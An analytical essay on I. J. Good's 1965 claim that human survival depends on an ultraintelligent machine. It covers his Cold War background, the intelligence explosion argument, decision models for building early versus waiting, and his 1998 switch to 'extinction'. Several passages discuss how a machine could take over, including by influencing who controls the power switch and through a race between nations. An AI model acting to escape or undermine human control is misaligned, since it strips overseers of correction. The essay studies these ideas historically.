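# I. J. Good's claim that human survival depends on an ultraintelligent machine, and his later change to "extinction"

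## What did Good claim in 1965, and what was the Cold War setting?

Irving John (I. J.) Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. He opened his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He meant a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work, which most writers now call a superintelligence. People mostly remember the paper for a passage two pages later, where Good argues that such a machine would design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

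The opening sentence (the survival thesis) is less familiar. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, says in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), that writers on the subject almost always leave it out. He also brought to light a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

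### Codebreaker and government scientist

Good took a doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and joined Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking, that May. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) reconstructs his work there. For two years he worked under Alan Turing in Hut 8, the section that attacked the German navy's Enigma cipher. From Turing he learned the Bayesian approach to statistics, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in. In September 1943 he moved to the mathematician Max Newman's section, which attacked a German teleprinter cipher with the help of Colossus, one of the first large electronic computers. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, Good produced more than half of the theory for using Colossus. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), a December 1993 interview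 with a former pupil, Good recalled that he and Turing also talked about machine intelligence and automatic chess.

After three years of teaching at Manchester, Good went back to secret work. In a curriculum vitae, Good (2004) gives the posts and dates:

- 1948–59: Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency that succeeded Bletchley Park
- 1959–62: Admiralty Research Laboratory
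- 1962–64: consultant to the Communications Research Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, in the United States
- 1964–67: senior research fellow at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory
- from 1967: professor of statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute

By Zabell's count, Good spent 20 of his first 26 years after the doctorate outside universities, mostly in defence-related establishments. He told Banks that he had joined GCHQ partly because "the Cold War was heating up" and he thought he could do more good there. He also disliked lecturing, and Cambridge University Press had turned down his first book. Almost nothing is known about the work itself. When Banks asked what kind of mathematics it had involved, Good said it was better not to answer. Zabell found only one hint that Good at some point worked on VENONA, the American and British project to decipher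 Soviet messages.

By the time Good wrote about the survival of man, he had been a government scientist for most of the Cold War. He also sat on official committees on communication theory and signals between 1953 and about 1962. We can't tell from this work what he thought threatened human survival.

### The intelligence explosion argument

The paper fills pages 31 to 88 of a yearly survey volume, as the bibliography dblp lists it under *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965), between a chapter on information retrieval and one on digital training devices. Most of it is a theory of how brains store memories and meanings. Only section 2, some four pages, deals with ultraintelligent machines and their value, and the famous argument takes up a single paragraph there. Laid out in steps, it runs:

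1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

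The first three steps follow mostly from the definition. Humans design the first machine, and it is a far better designer than any human, so it ought to be able to improve on their work, and so on itself. There is a small gap here, because a machine might surpass any one person and still fall short of the large organisation that built it. The bigger gap is at step 4. An explosion takes more than one round of improvement, so each new machine has to find the next improvement at least about as easily as its predecessor did. Good says the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he doesn't argue for it. He gives no rate of growth and no reason why the problems shouldn't get harder as fast as the machines get better.

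Good addresses one objection, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. This answers the objection because the machine would benefit from its own work instead of building a replacement.

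Quotations tend to drop the proviso in step 5, the docility condition. Barrat prints the passage without it, then prints the last sentence again in full to show what was missing. With the proviso, Good is saying that we can stop inventing only if the machine is under control, and that the machine will tell us how to control it. This is odd, because we would have to rely on the machine's advice about control before we had any control. The machine would therefore have to be docile from the start, and Good does not explain how a designer would make it so.

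Like later writers, Good himself sometimes omits the proviso about control. In the paper's conclusions he writes that the machine "will be the last invention that man need make" because it will lead to an intelligence explosion, and he attaches no condition. The survival thesis on the first page has no condition either. A fair reading has to apply the proviso in both places, since it would be strange for human survival to depend on a machine that nobody could control, but Good leaves readers to infer this.

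### How Good expected the machine to come about

In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought this showed how highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of only ordinary intellect would be a waste of money. But if someone could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent.

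Good offers no calculation for the factor of two, but a remark in section 5 suggests why he found it believable. A baby's early learning about objects and sounds seemed to him more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. If so, he wrote, most of the struggle would lie in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. On that view, most of the hard work comes before human-level intelligence, and going well past that level takes comparatively little effort.

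Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network, made of simple connected units modelled on nerve cells. He estimated that the human cortex had about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and that all of them could work at once. Electronic parts might run a million times faster than neurons, but the brain did so much more in parallel than any existing computer that he thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He hedged on this point, because reliable electronic components might need fewer operations than a brain does. To save wiring, he suggested giving the units tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with the accuracy of their tuning representing the strength of a connection. The network would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, and would use a conventional computer for more formal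 calculations. Radio links between units have not been widely adopted, but the neural network was a good guess, since the leading AI systems today are built around very large ones.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century *and* that it would be the last invention people need make. He had been even more optimistic a few years earlier. In a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years, if it came within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. The IEEE Computer Society also quotes a 1962 speculation that by 1978 a machine of a million units might be large enough to model the cerebral cortex. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. The missed date matters for the word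 "early" in the survival thesis, because Good expected the machine within a few decades, but it does not refute the argument about what such a machine would do.

### What the Cold War had to do with it

In a note on the first page, Good says he based the paper on talks from October 1962, at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles, and January 1963, at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the professional body of electrical engineers. He dates the first draft to April 1963 and a "slightly amended" version to May 1964. He gives his Oxford address but thanks a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so at least some of the work on the manuscript dates from his time there.

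The Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasted from 16 to 28 October 1962. Good gave his Los Angeles talk that same month and finished his draft within half a year of the crisis, so nuclear war was probably on his mind. It is less clear whether the talks already included the survival thesis. The title he gave the published version of the January talk mentions semantics and the "economical construction" of an artificial intelligence, which doesn't suggest a talk about the end of mankind.

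Barrat sets the paper against a longer list of events: a hostile Soviet Union, the missile crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the war in Southeast Asia. Some of these events came too late to influence the first draft. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, seven months after that draft, so his death could have influenced only the amendments. American advisers were in Vietnam well before 1963, but the Gulf of Tonkin incident (August 1964) and the landing of the first American combat units (March 1965) came after Good had finished the amended version.

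The explosion argument is older than the missile crisis. In his 1959 lecture, Good said that people could set a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". The events of 1962 therefore can't have given him the idea, though they could have prompted him to put the claim about survival before it.

Good never mentions nuclear weapons, war or the Soviet Union in the paper. He comes closest in section 6, where he uses "cerebral atomic reactor" as a figure of speech for a cortex that needs something to keep its activity in check, and a firing squad as an example in the mathematics of causes. In the pages where he tries to put a money value on an ultraintelligent machine, he describes the problems it might save us from only as those "created by microbes and men". The phrase puts microbes first, and although "men" could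 refer to nuclear war, it could also refer to overpopulation or bad government.

In a 1998 note, which Barrat quotes, Good describes the survival thesis as his words "during the Cold War" and then gives his second thoughts. The phrase naturally suggests that the Cold War was part of his reason for the thesis, and it is the best evidence for that reading. But it's a single phrase, written more than thirty years later, and it may only give the date. When Good talked to Banks about where the paper came from, he named the Perceptron, an early neural network that he had evaluated for IBM, and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb on how groups of brain cells work together. Those explain the paper's neural network and brain theory, but not the survival thesis in its first sentence.

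The rest is Barrat's interpretation, and he mostly marks it as such. He writes that Good saw humanity beset by "the nuclear arms race, pollution, war, and so on", but the list is Barrat's own, and he says only that Good "might have been thinking" about problems like the crises of the 1960s. Barrat also suggests that Good, having watched machines help to defeat a mortal enemy at Bletchley Park, perhaps hoped that a much better machine could do it again. Golde Holtzman, a friend and fellow statistician, told Barrat that the Second World War, the Holocaust and Britain's treatment of Turing stirred Good's feelings. Barrat says this contributed to a link "in my mind" between Good's war work and the paper.

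It is an attractive guess. Good does not mention Colossus in the paper, but that is no evidence against the guess, since the wartime work was still secret and he could not have written about it. His failure to mention nuclear war is some evidence against it, because anyone could write about that in 1963, and he found room in section 2 for androids that feel pain and for the possibility that some whales are ultraintelligent.

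## Why would survival depend on such a machine, and why early?

Good states the survival thesis and immediately turns to engineering. He says we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought to design such a machine, and the rest of the opening paragraph is about how to build it. He comes closest to defending the thesis in section 2, where he asks what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, since he expects it to cost a great deal. He writes there that it will give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", but he doesn't say how.

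### The price of the machine in keynes

Good based his unit of value on C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good reasons that an ultraintelligent machine is worth far more "by definition". Given what it would do for human survival, he thinks a value of one "megakeynes", a million times Carter's figure, might not be extravagant. That is £10^17, or about £30 million for each of the roughly three billion people then alive.

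Good is too quick to treat the machine's value as true "by definition". He defines the machine by its intellectual ability, but Keynes was valuable largely because governments acted on his ideas. A machine whose advice nobody followed wouldn't be worth much, however intelligent it was.

As for the cost, Good suggests that a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubts that anyone would put up more than about a "millikeynes", a thousandth of a keynes, and jokes that even this might be hard to get without building the machine first. He then asks how likely success would have to be to justify spending that much. The sum is short:

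- Value of success: 1 megakeynes = 10^6 keynes = £10^17
- Cost of trying: 1 millikeynes = 10^−3 keynes = £100 million
- Break-even chance of success: cost divided by value = 10^−3 / 10^6 = 10^−9

So a chance of one in a billion would be enough. Good's printed figure is uncertain, because an online transcription of the paper has "108", followed by a transcriber's note to check the superscript. The digits suggest 10^−8, which would be ten times the break-even chance, but the amounts he gives imply 10^−9. The difference hardly matters, because either chance is tiny. A chance of roughly one in three million would have justified even the full hundred-billion-dollar simulation, which would have cost about a third of a keynes at the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound.

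The same calculation would justify many other projects, because it places such a high value on human survival. Spending £100 million on disarmament talks, for example, would pass the test if the talks had a one-in-a-billion chance of securing human survival indefinitely. The calculation is a reason to spend money on the machine if nothing can go badly wrong, but it gives no reason to think that survival depends on the machine rather than on something else.

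### What the uncertain sign does to the sum

Good knew that things could go badly wrong. In the sentence where he estimates the machine's value, he also says that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative. In the next sentence he raises the "opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant".

Good doesn't explain "redundant". In Britain a redundant worker is one whose job no longer exists, so he may have meant that people would live on with nothing useful to do. In the *Fortune* feature *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) described a related fear, that computers would tempt people to give up making the important decisions, including moral ones. Burck added that this fear would be academic if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, because their judgments would then be superior too. But Good offers redundancy as the opposite of surviving indefinitely,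 which suggests something worse than idleness. The ambiguity matters because idle people are still alive, so mass idleness would make the machine less valuable without making the survival thesis false.

Good's sum leaves the bad outcome out. He counts success, which brings in a megakeynes, and failure, which loses only the money. Suppose instead that the project has a probability p of ending well and a probability q of ending badly, and otherwise just wastes the money. Let a good ending be worth V, let a bad one cost the same amount V, and call the cost of the project c. The project is then worth paying for only if

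pV − qV > c, which is the same as p − q > c/V.

With Good's amounts, c/V is one in a billion. So p must exceed q by at least one in a billion, which in practice means the good outcome has to be more likely than the bad one. If the bad outcome is ten times as bad as the good one is good, the good one has to be more than ten times as likely.

Suppose a project has one chance in a million of ending well and two in a million of ending badly. By Good's calculation, its expected gain is one keynes, a thousand times its cost. But if a bad ending would lose as much as a good one would gain, counting both gives an expected loss of one keynes. A small chance of success can justify the project only if the chance of disaster is even smaller, and Good estimates neither.

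On a more charitable reading, the megakeynes may be an average that already allows for bad outcomes, since he mentions the uncertain sign before he gives the value. In that case the sum is right as it stands. But a large positive average assumes that the good outcomes outweigh the bad ones, and a worried reader would want him to show that they do.

### The missing premises

"Depends on" could mean that people will not survive without the machine, or only that the machine improves their odds. Good's remark about a "good chance" doesn't establish either claim, because it gives the odds with the machine but not the odds without it. If humanity had a 70% chance with the machine and a 65% chance without it, building it would help, but it would be odd to say that survival depended on it. If the chances were 5% with the machine and zero without it, survival would depend on it, even though the machine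 would probably not save us.

Good's opening sentence reads like the claim of necessity, and it also sounds like advice to get on with building. To support both, he would need something like these premises, which he never sets out:

1. Humanity faces other dangers that are grave enough to end it, and they will continue.
2. Human intelligence cannot remove them.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can.
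4. People will be able to control the machine.
5. Delay costs more than it gains.

The claim that the machine is necessary rests mainly on the first two points. If the other dangers will wipe us out and only an ultraintelligent machine can stop them, then survival depends on the machine, whether or not it turns out to be safe. The other three points make it a good idea to build the machine soon.

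Good's word "indefinitely" gives some support to the premise about continuing dangers, because over a long enough future even a small steady risk is fatal unless something removes it. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But the argument depends on the risk staying steady. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every fifty years, perhaps because governments get better at managing their weapons, the chance of surviving forever is about 48%, even without the machine. The danger also has to be one that could kill everybody, since humanity would survive a war or plague that killed half of all people.

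Of these dangers, disease, the "microbes" in Good's phrase about the problems created by microbes and men, seems the most likely to be beyond human intelligence. People die of infections because nobody has yet worked out how to cure them, and a better intellect might. War is different because governments in 1963 knew how to avoid nuclear war but didn't trust one another. It isn't obvious that a more intelligent machine would create trust, although it might find new ways to verify a treaty.

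Good writes that until someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, men and machines working in very close partnership will perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. He gives the example of a chess player who supplies the imagination and leaves routine calculation to a computer. He expected such partnerships to be impressive enough by about 1980 to attract large grants for further work. So it is fairer to compare an ultraintelligent machine with people who have steadily better computers than with unaided people. If people with computers could deal with the microbes and the weapons, survival would not depend on ultraintelligence.

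Good is tentative about the premise that the machine can remove the dangers. He says the machines will create social problems of their own but might be able to solve both these and the older ones. This premise is also in tension with the one about control. A machine that only gives advice is easier to control, but it can end an arms race only if governments follow its advice. A machine that could make governments disarm would have more power than any of them, and it is hard to see who could then switch it off. Good addresses control through the docility condition, and in his 1959 lecture, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he had written that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". He gives no method for making machines docile or for giving them that aim.

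### Does it have to be early?

Good calls his remarks about the machine's value and its dangers "very real and urgent", but he gives no reason for hurry. A steady danger would make the machine necessary *eventually*. To show that it must be built "early", he needs the last premise, that delay does more harm than good.

The case for haste is that humanity remains exposed to other dangers each year it goes without the machine. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes an early advocate of this view, who held that the longer humanity takes to build the machine, the more likely it is to wipe itself out first. The case for waiting is that designers may learn how to build a safer machine. Good's account of the design process gives this some support. He expected designers to find the right settings for the neural network by successive approximation, and he thought people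 would have to build small machines before anyone could plan the full one. Practice on small machines could make a later machine safer than an earlier one.

A simple model shows how the two considerations trade off. It is an illustration and not Good's own. Let m0 be the chance that the machine destroys humanity if we build it now, and m1 the chance if we build it after waiting T years. Let h be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Assume that a safe machine puts an end to those other causes as soon as it exists. Then:

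- the chance of survival if we build now is 1 − m0
- the chance of survival if we wait is (1 − h)^T × (1 − m1)

The second formula has two factors because people who wait have to survive both the wait and the machine. Suppose the machine's risk is 30% now and would be 20% in ten years. Building now gives a 70% chance of survival. If the other dangers pose a 1% risk each year, waiting gives 0.99^10 × 0.8, or 72%, which is slightly safer. If they pose a 2% risk each year, waiting gives 65%, so building now is safer. The two options are equal at about 1.3% a year.

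The table keeps the risk of building now at 30% and varies the yearly risk from other causes.

| Yearly risk from other causes | Chance of surviving a ten-year wait | Overall chance if we wait and the machine's risk falls to 20% | Level the machine's risk must fall below for the ten-year wait to pay | Longest wait, in whole years, that could pay for a perfectly safe machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
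| 0.1% | 99% | 79% | 29% | 356 |
| 1% | 90% | 72% | 23% | 35 |
| 2% | 82% | 65% | 14% | 17 |
| 5% | 60% | 48% | no level is low enough | 6 |

Delay helps only if the machine's risk falls fast enough to outweigh the added risk from other dangers. If ten years go by and the machine is no safer, m1 equals m0 and the delay has only added risk. When the machine's risk starts at 30%, one more year's delay improves our chances if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.7 of a percentage point when h is 1%, or about 1.4 points when h is 2%. In the example, the machine's risk falls by an average of one point a year, so waiting is better when h is 1% and worse when h is 2%.

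The last column also bears on whether the machine is necessary. At a 1% yearly risk from other causes, humanity could go 35 years without the machine and still have a better chance of surviving that period than if it had taken the 30% gamble at the start. After that the gamble looks better, provided that the yearly risk hasn't fallen. At 0.1% a year, it takes more than three centuries for the gamble to look better. Someone who wants the machine early therefore has to believe that the other dangers are large, that the machine is already fairly safe, or that waiting won't make it much safer.

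The model counts only survival, so it leaves out the people whom a good machine might have cured during the wait. It also assumes that humanity can choose to wait, but rivalry between states could make that impossible.

The assumption that most favours haste is that a safe machine ends all the other dangers. If it only halves them, from 2% a year to 1%, people who build now face a 30% risk from the machine followed by ten years at 1%, which leaves them a 63% chance of being alive at the end of the decade. People who wait still have a 65% chance, and from then on both groups face the same yearly risk. Waiting now gives better odds in the case where building at once did before, although the risk from the machine is unchanged.

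## Did Good change his mind, and how do we know?

Good wrote about machines exterminating humanity several years before he wrote that human survival depended on them, so extinction was not a new idea to him by the time of the 1998 note. We need to put his earlier statements in chronological order to see how far he moved.

### What Good wrote before 1998

Good gave his IBM lecture on 17 December 1958, and IBM issued it the following June. Most of it is about perceptrons and the structure of the brain, and he discusses the intelligence explosion only at the end. He expects people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, after which nobody will need to work. He writes that how the machines handle the problem will determine whether this leads to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", so he advises giving them the aim of serving human beings.

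Good ended the lecture with a worry about how quickly machines might improve. He thought a mechanical brain probably wouldn't be much use until it was near a "critical size". In that case there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This reason for hurry differs from the one in the survival thesis, because starting early on weak machines was meant to give people more time before the strong ones.

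In 1962 Good edited a book called *The Scientist Speculates* and wrote a chapter for it on the social implications of artificial intelligence. In the lines Barrat quotes, Good says that intelligent machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, because their own existence would create problems. The disappearance of disease would cause overpopulation, and the efficient low-grade robots designed by the main machines would cause unemployment. Both problems would result from the machines' success, and the quoted lines don't mention human extinction. The survival thesis followed in 1965, along with the uncertain sign and the remark that the human race might become redundant.

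Good wrote most fully about the dangers five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970). He stressed both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, which he still thought might arrive within a few decades. He proposed an association to deal with the dangers, and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace" based on computerised international cooperation.

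*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, which quotes several longer passages from the same article. Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He thought even a small chance of an early machine was reason enough to start discussing them, because the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad".

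Some people had suggested that we could prevent a takeover by being ready to switch off the power. Good didn't think this was enough, because a machine whose advice people followed could influence who controlled the switch. He thought we would therefore have to watch the machine's "motivation", if possible, just as we should with politicians. By 1970, then, he had seen that the machine's advice might defeat our control of it. This undermines his 1965 condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

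In another passage Good imagines that the machines have taken over and that men have become "redundant and ultimately extinct". This helps clarify what he meant by "redundant" in 1965. At least by 1970, he thought redundancy could follow a takeover and lead to extinction. He didn't regard extinction as the worst possible result. If machines can't be conscious, he wrote, they would leave a pointless "zombie world" with a utility of zero. He ranked that above the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, whose utility he judged to be negative.

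By 1982 Good was asking how anyone could design an ethical machine when 2,500 years of philosophy had not come close to solving the problems involved. In the passage lukeprog quotes, he says that building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve philosophical problems "cannot be ruled out". Even this mild endorsement is hard to reconcile with his 1970 warning, because people would have to trust the machine's moral advice before they knew whether its own motives were good.

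Banks interviewed Good on 23 December 1993, less than five years before the award year. Good talks about the 1965 paper, but only about neural networks, learning and his idea of radio links between artificial neurons. He doesn't mention human survival, danger from machines or extinction. Banks didn't ask about them, and his next question was about Good's move to the Institute for Defense Analyses. Good did volunteer that he had once wrongly thought a single computer would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles. If he already thought the first sentence of his best-known paper on machines was wrong, this would have been a natural occasion to say so. But he was telling stories about his career to a statistics journal, so his silence is only weak evidence that the change came later.

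### The 1998 note

The IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998 for his codebreaking and his work on early computers. The citation doesn't mention artificial intelligence. Good supplied a biography for the occasion and wrote it in the third person. In the passage that Barrat prints, Good quotes the survival thesis, describes it as his words during the Cold War, and then makes four remarks:

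- He now "suspects" that the right word is "extinction" and not "survival".
- Competition between countries means, he thinks, that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over".
- He compares people to lemmings.
- He recalls having said that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

Good *thinks* that we can't stop a takeover, but he only *suspects* extinction. The difference makes sense, because extinction by machines requires a takeover and then something more. Someone who gave takeover a 90% chance, and extinction a 60% chance if takeover happened, would put extinction from this cause at 54%, which roughly fits the word "suspects".

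Good explains why machines would take over but not why the takeover would lead to extinction. Machines that controlled human affairs might look after people, ignore them or keep a few of them. His lemming image partly supplies the missing reason, since in popular legend lemmings follow one another over a cliff. It also suits a race between countries, in which each runs because the others do. Still, the image expresses Good's feelings about the outcome without explaining why he expected it.

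Good's last remark, about the *deus ex machina*, repeats a line from the opening paragraph of the 1965 paper. The phrase refers to the god who arrives by stage machinery at the end of an ancient play and sorts out the plot. In the paper, the line comes just after Good's prediction about neural networks, so "in his own image" means that people would model the machine on the human brain. Straight after the lemmings, it sounds like a gloomy joke about human character, and Good may have enjoyed that. But he presents it as something he had said before, so it shouldn't count as further evidence that he had become a pessimist.

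If we make the substitution literally, we get "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Read strictly, this would mean that humanity is safe as long as nobody builds the machine early. That is a strange claim for a pessimist to make, because it ignores war and disease and implies that we could save ourselves by holding back, whereas Good was pessimistic because he thought we can't hold back. The two claims are compatible, since our extinction could depend on a machine that we can't avoid building. The substitution also keeps the word "early", although Good says nothing in the passage to suggest that a late machine would be safer. He was probably playing on his own sentence, and seems to have meant that countries will compete, the machines will take over, and we will probably go extinct as a result.

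Even this paraphrase leaves some doubt whether competition would force countries to build the machines or to hand decisions over to machines they already have. In the second case, they would do so because a country that kept people in charge would fall behind. Both ideas were decades old by 1998. lukeprog quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that major nations would have to surrender control to machines or submit to nations that had already done so. *Colossus*, a novel by Dennis Feltham Jones from the same year, has the United States and the Soviet Union racing to build superintelligent computers, one of which takes control of the planet.

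The timing is also odd. Good assigns the survival thesis to the Cold War, as if its end had weakened the case. Yet international competition was surely fiercer in 1965 than in 1998, seven years after the Soviet Union broke up. Perhaps nuclear war, which the machine might have saved us from, had come to look less likely, while enough rivalry remained to keep countries building such machines. In the previous section's model of waiting, a lower yearly risk from other causes makes it better to wait, so this change would have weakened the case for an early machine. But this is a guess, because Good doesn't explain what changed his mind.

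### Where the note came from

After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Blacksburg, the home of Virginia Tech, and asked Leslie Pendleton whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion. Pendleton had met Good in 1980 and worked as his assistant. She said that he had changed his mind about it, but that she would have to look through his papers before she could say more. On Barrat's last day in town, she remembered that the occasion was the 1998 award, and she gave him a copy of the biography.

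Barrat writes that Good submitted the biography but that nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. He adds that "probably only Pendleton knew it existed". That can't be quite right if Good submitted it, since somebody at the Society must have received it.

At least some of what Good wrote for the award was published elsewhere. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* quotes two passages from "excerpts" of his acceptance speech on Chilton Computing, a website with pages on the Atlas Computer Laboratory, where Good once worked. In one, Good recalls writing to Turing in 1948 about resonance circuits in the brain and chess-playing machines. In the other, he recalls joking in 1951 about displaying chess positions on a computer's monitoring tubes. He doesn't mention survival or extinction in either. He refers to himself as "I" in these passages but as "he" in the one Barrat prints, so the speech and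 the biography may be separate documents.

It is unclear whether the excerpts on Chilton Computing include the remark about extinction, and whether they went online before Barrat's book came out in 2013. If both are true, Barrat rediscovered a remark that was already public, and there is a second source for the wording. Otherwise the wording depends on Barrat's transcription of Pendleton's copy.

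The IEEE Computer Society's pages don't settle the matter, because neither its award profile of Good nor its longer biography of him includes the passage. The biography's list of honours stops at 1990 and omits the 1998 award, which suggests that most of it predates Good's note. If so, we shouldn't expect to find the passage there.

So a good deal depends on whether Barrat is accurate, and he does make mistakes:

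- He puts Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park instead of Hut 8.
- He gives Good's birth year as 1915, although Good was born on 9 December 1916. Barrat's own statement that Good died at 92 fits only the later year.
- He makes Good 52 on his move to Virginia in July 1967, when Good was 50.
- He says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron in 1960. In his curriculum vitae, Good (2004) dates the work to 1958/59, and he was already lecturing on perceptrons at IBM in December 1958.

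These background errors don't affect the wording of the note. Barrat is much more accurate with quotations. His quotations of Good on why neural networks might lead to an intelligent machine, and on God's habit of sending coincidences to people who doubt Her, match the interview with Banks word for word. He cuts some words from the note just before the survival thesis, but he marks the cut and shows no others from there to the end of the passage. It is reasonable to trust him on what the biography says.

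Pendleton's memory adds a little support, because she told Barrat about the change before she found the document, but she may have been remembering the document itself. Her description was also loose, since in the note Good still expects an intelligence explosion and gives up only the hope that it will turn out well.

In March 2005, when Good was 88, Virginia Tech reissued his 1965 paper as a technical report, with an abstract that still begins with "The survival of man". This is weak evidence that he had gone back to his old view or had never seriously left it, because Virginia Tech labelled the text as a reprint from 1965, and people don't normally rewrite a reprint to match an author's latest opinion. The catalogue entry lists the report as three pages long and gives no sign that Good checked the wording or wrote anything new. A new preface by Good defending the word "survival" would have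 been real evidence.

### A reversal, or a change of weight?

The note surprised Barrat, who calls it a "U-turn" because he had always grouped Good with optimists like the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Good's earlier writings make the change less surprising. In 1958 he named extermination as one of two possible outcomes, and in 1970 he wrote about human extinction after a machine takeover. Other people had also seen both sides of his view. lukeprog quotes Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that human survival "may" depend on the early construction of the machine, and added in the same sentence that the machine may instead take over and make the human race redundant.

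By 1998 Good thought the bad outcome was more likely than he had in 1970. His earlier writing discussed what would follow *if* the machines took over, but in 1998 he wrote that we can't prevent a takeover.

We don't know how far his probabilities moved, because he gave no figures. That is a pity, since he was willing to put numbers on stranger things. His friend Golde Holtzman told Barrat that Good had raised his probability for the existence of God from zero to 0.1. But we can work out how much evidence different changes of mind would have needed, using a unit that Good learned from Turing. The deciban measures the weight of a piece of evidence, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. One deciban is roughly the smallest weight that a person can feel intuitively. Suppose that survival and extinction are the only two outcomes once the machine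 exists:

| Chance of survival before | Chance of survival after | Factor by which the odds of extinction rise | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 1.5 | 1.7 decibans |
| 70% | 30% | 5.4 | 7.4 decibans |
| 90% | 10% | 81 | 19 decibans |

Any of these changes would make "extinction" a better word than "survival", and the smallest requires less than two decibans of evidence. The new word could therefore reflect anything from a slight change of opinion to a complete one, though Good's remark about lemmings suggests that the change was more than slight.

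Even a slight change in Good's view would have reversed his advice. Once he thought extinction more likely than survival, his 1965 calculation no longer supported building the machine at all, let alone early, unless he gave the good outcome more weight than the bad one.

Good also changed his mind about what people could do. In 1958 he thought they could give the machines the right aim. In 1970 he thought they could found an association, discuss safeguards and watch the machines' motivation, and that computers might even help nations to cooperate. In 1982 he thought they could perhaps ask the machine about ethics. In the 1998 passage he proposes nothing, because he thinks competition between nations has taken the choice away. Good had long recognised both survival and extinction as possible outcomes. He reversed the survival thesis by giving more weight to extinction and losing confidence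 that people could choose between the two. The loss of confidence is the clearer change, because he states it without the word "suspects".

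## Does later argument and evidence favour "survival" or "extinction"?

In 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz restated Good's sentence to include both survival and extinction, and declined to choose between them. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, he doubts that a merely intelligent man could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device, though "the temptation to speculate seems irresistible". His doubt is reasonable about what such a machine would do, but it applies less to what happens before anyone builds one. There is some evidence on how dangerous the world is without the machine, whether countries can hold back from building it, and whether engineers can control what they build.

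### The case for building it anyway

The roboticist Hans Moravec sided with "survival" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the lines lukeprog quotes, he grants that intelligent machines threaten our existence, and that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. But he thinks we have "very little choice", because sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit or the sun will expand, and a bigger and more competent culture can deal better with such disasters. Since larger disasters are rarer, a culture that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever".

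This supplies a premise that Good left out, that other dangers will continue. But it is a much stronger reason to build the machine eventually than to build it early. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in a hundred million years. At that rate a century's delay adds a risk of one in a million, so waiting is worthwhile if it makes the machine safer by even that much. Natural dangers as a whole can't be very large either. Our species has lasted roughly 300,000 years, and if nature had posed even a one in ten thousand risk of extinction each year, the chance of lasting so long would have been less than one in ten trillion. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if we had died out. The case for building the machine early therefore has to rest on dangers that people create, such as weapons.

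Moravec also writes about the survival of a *culture*, and a culture made up entirely of machines might satisfy him. In that case his argument would favour building the machines even if people then died out, so it would give little support to Good's claim about "the survival of man".

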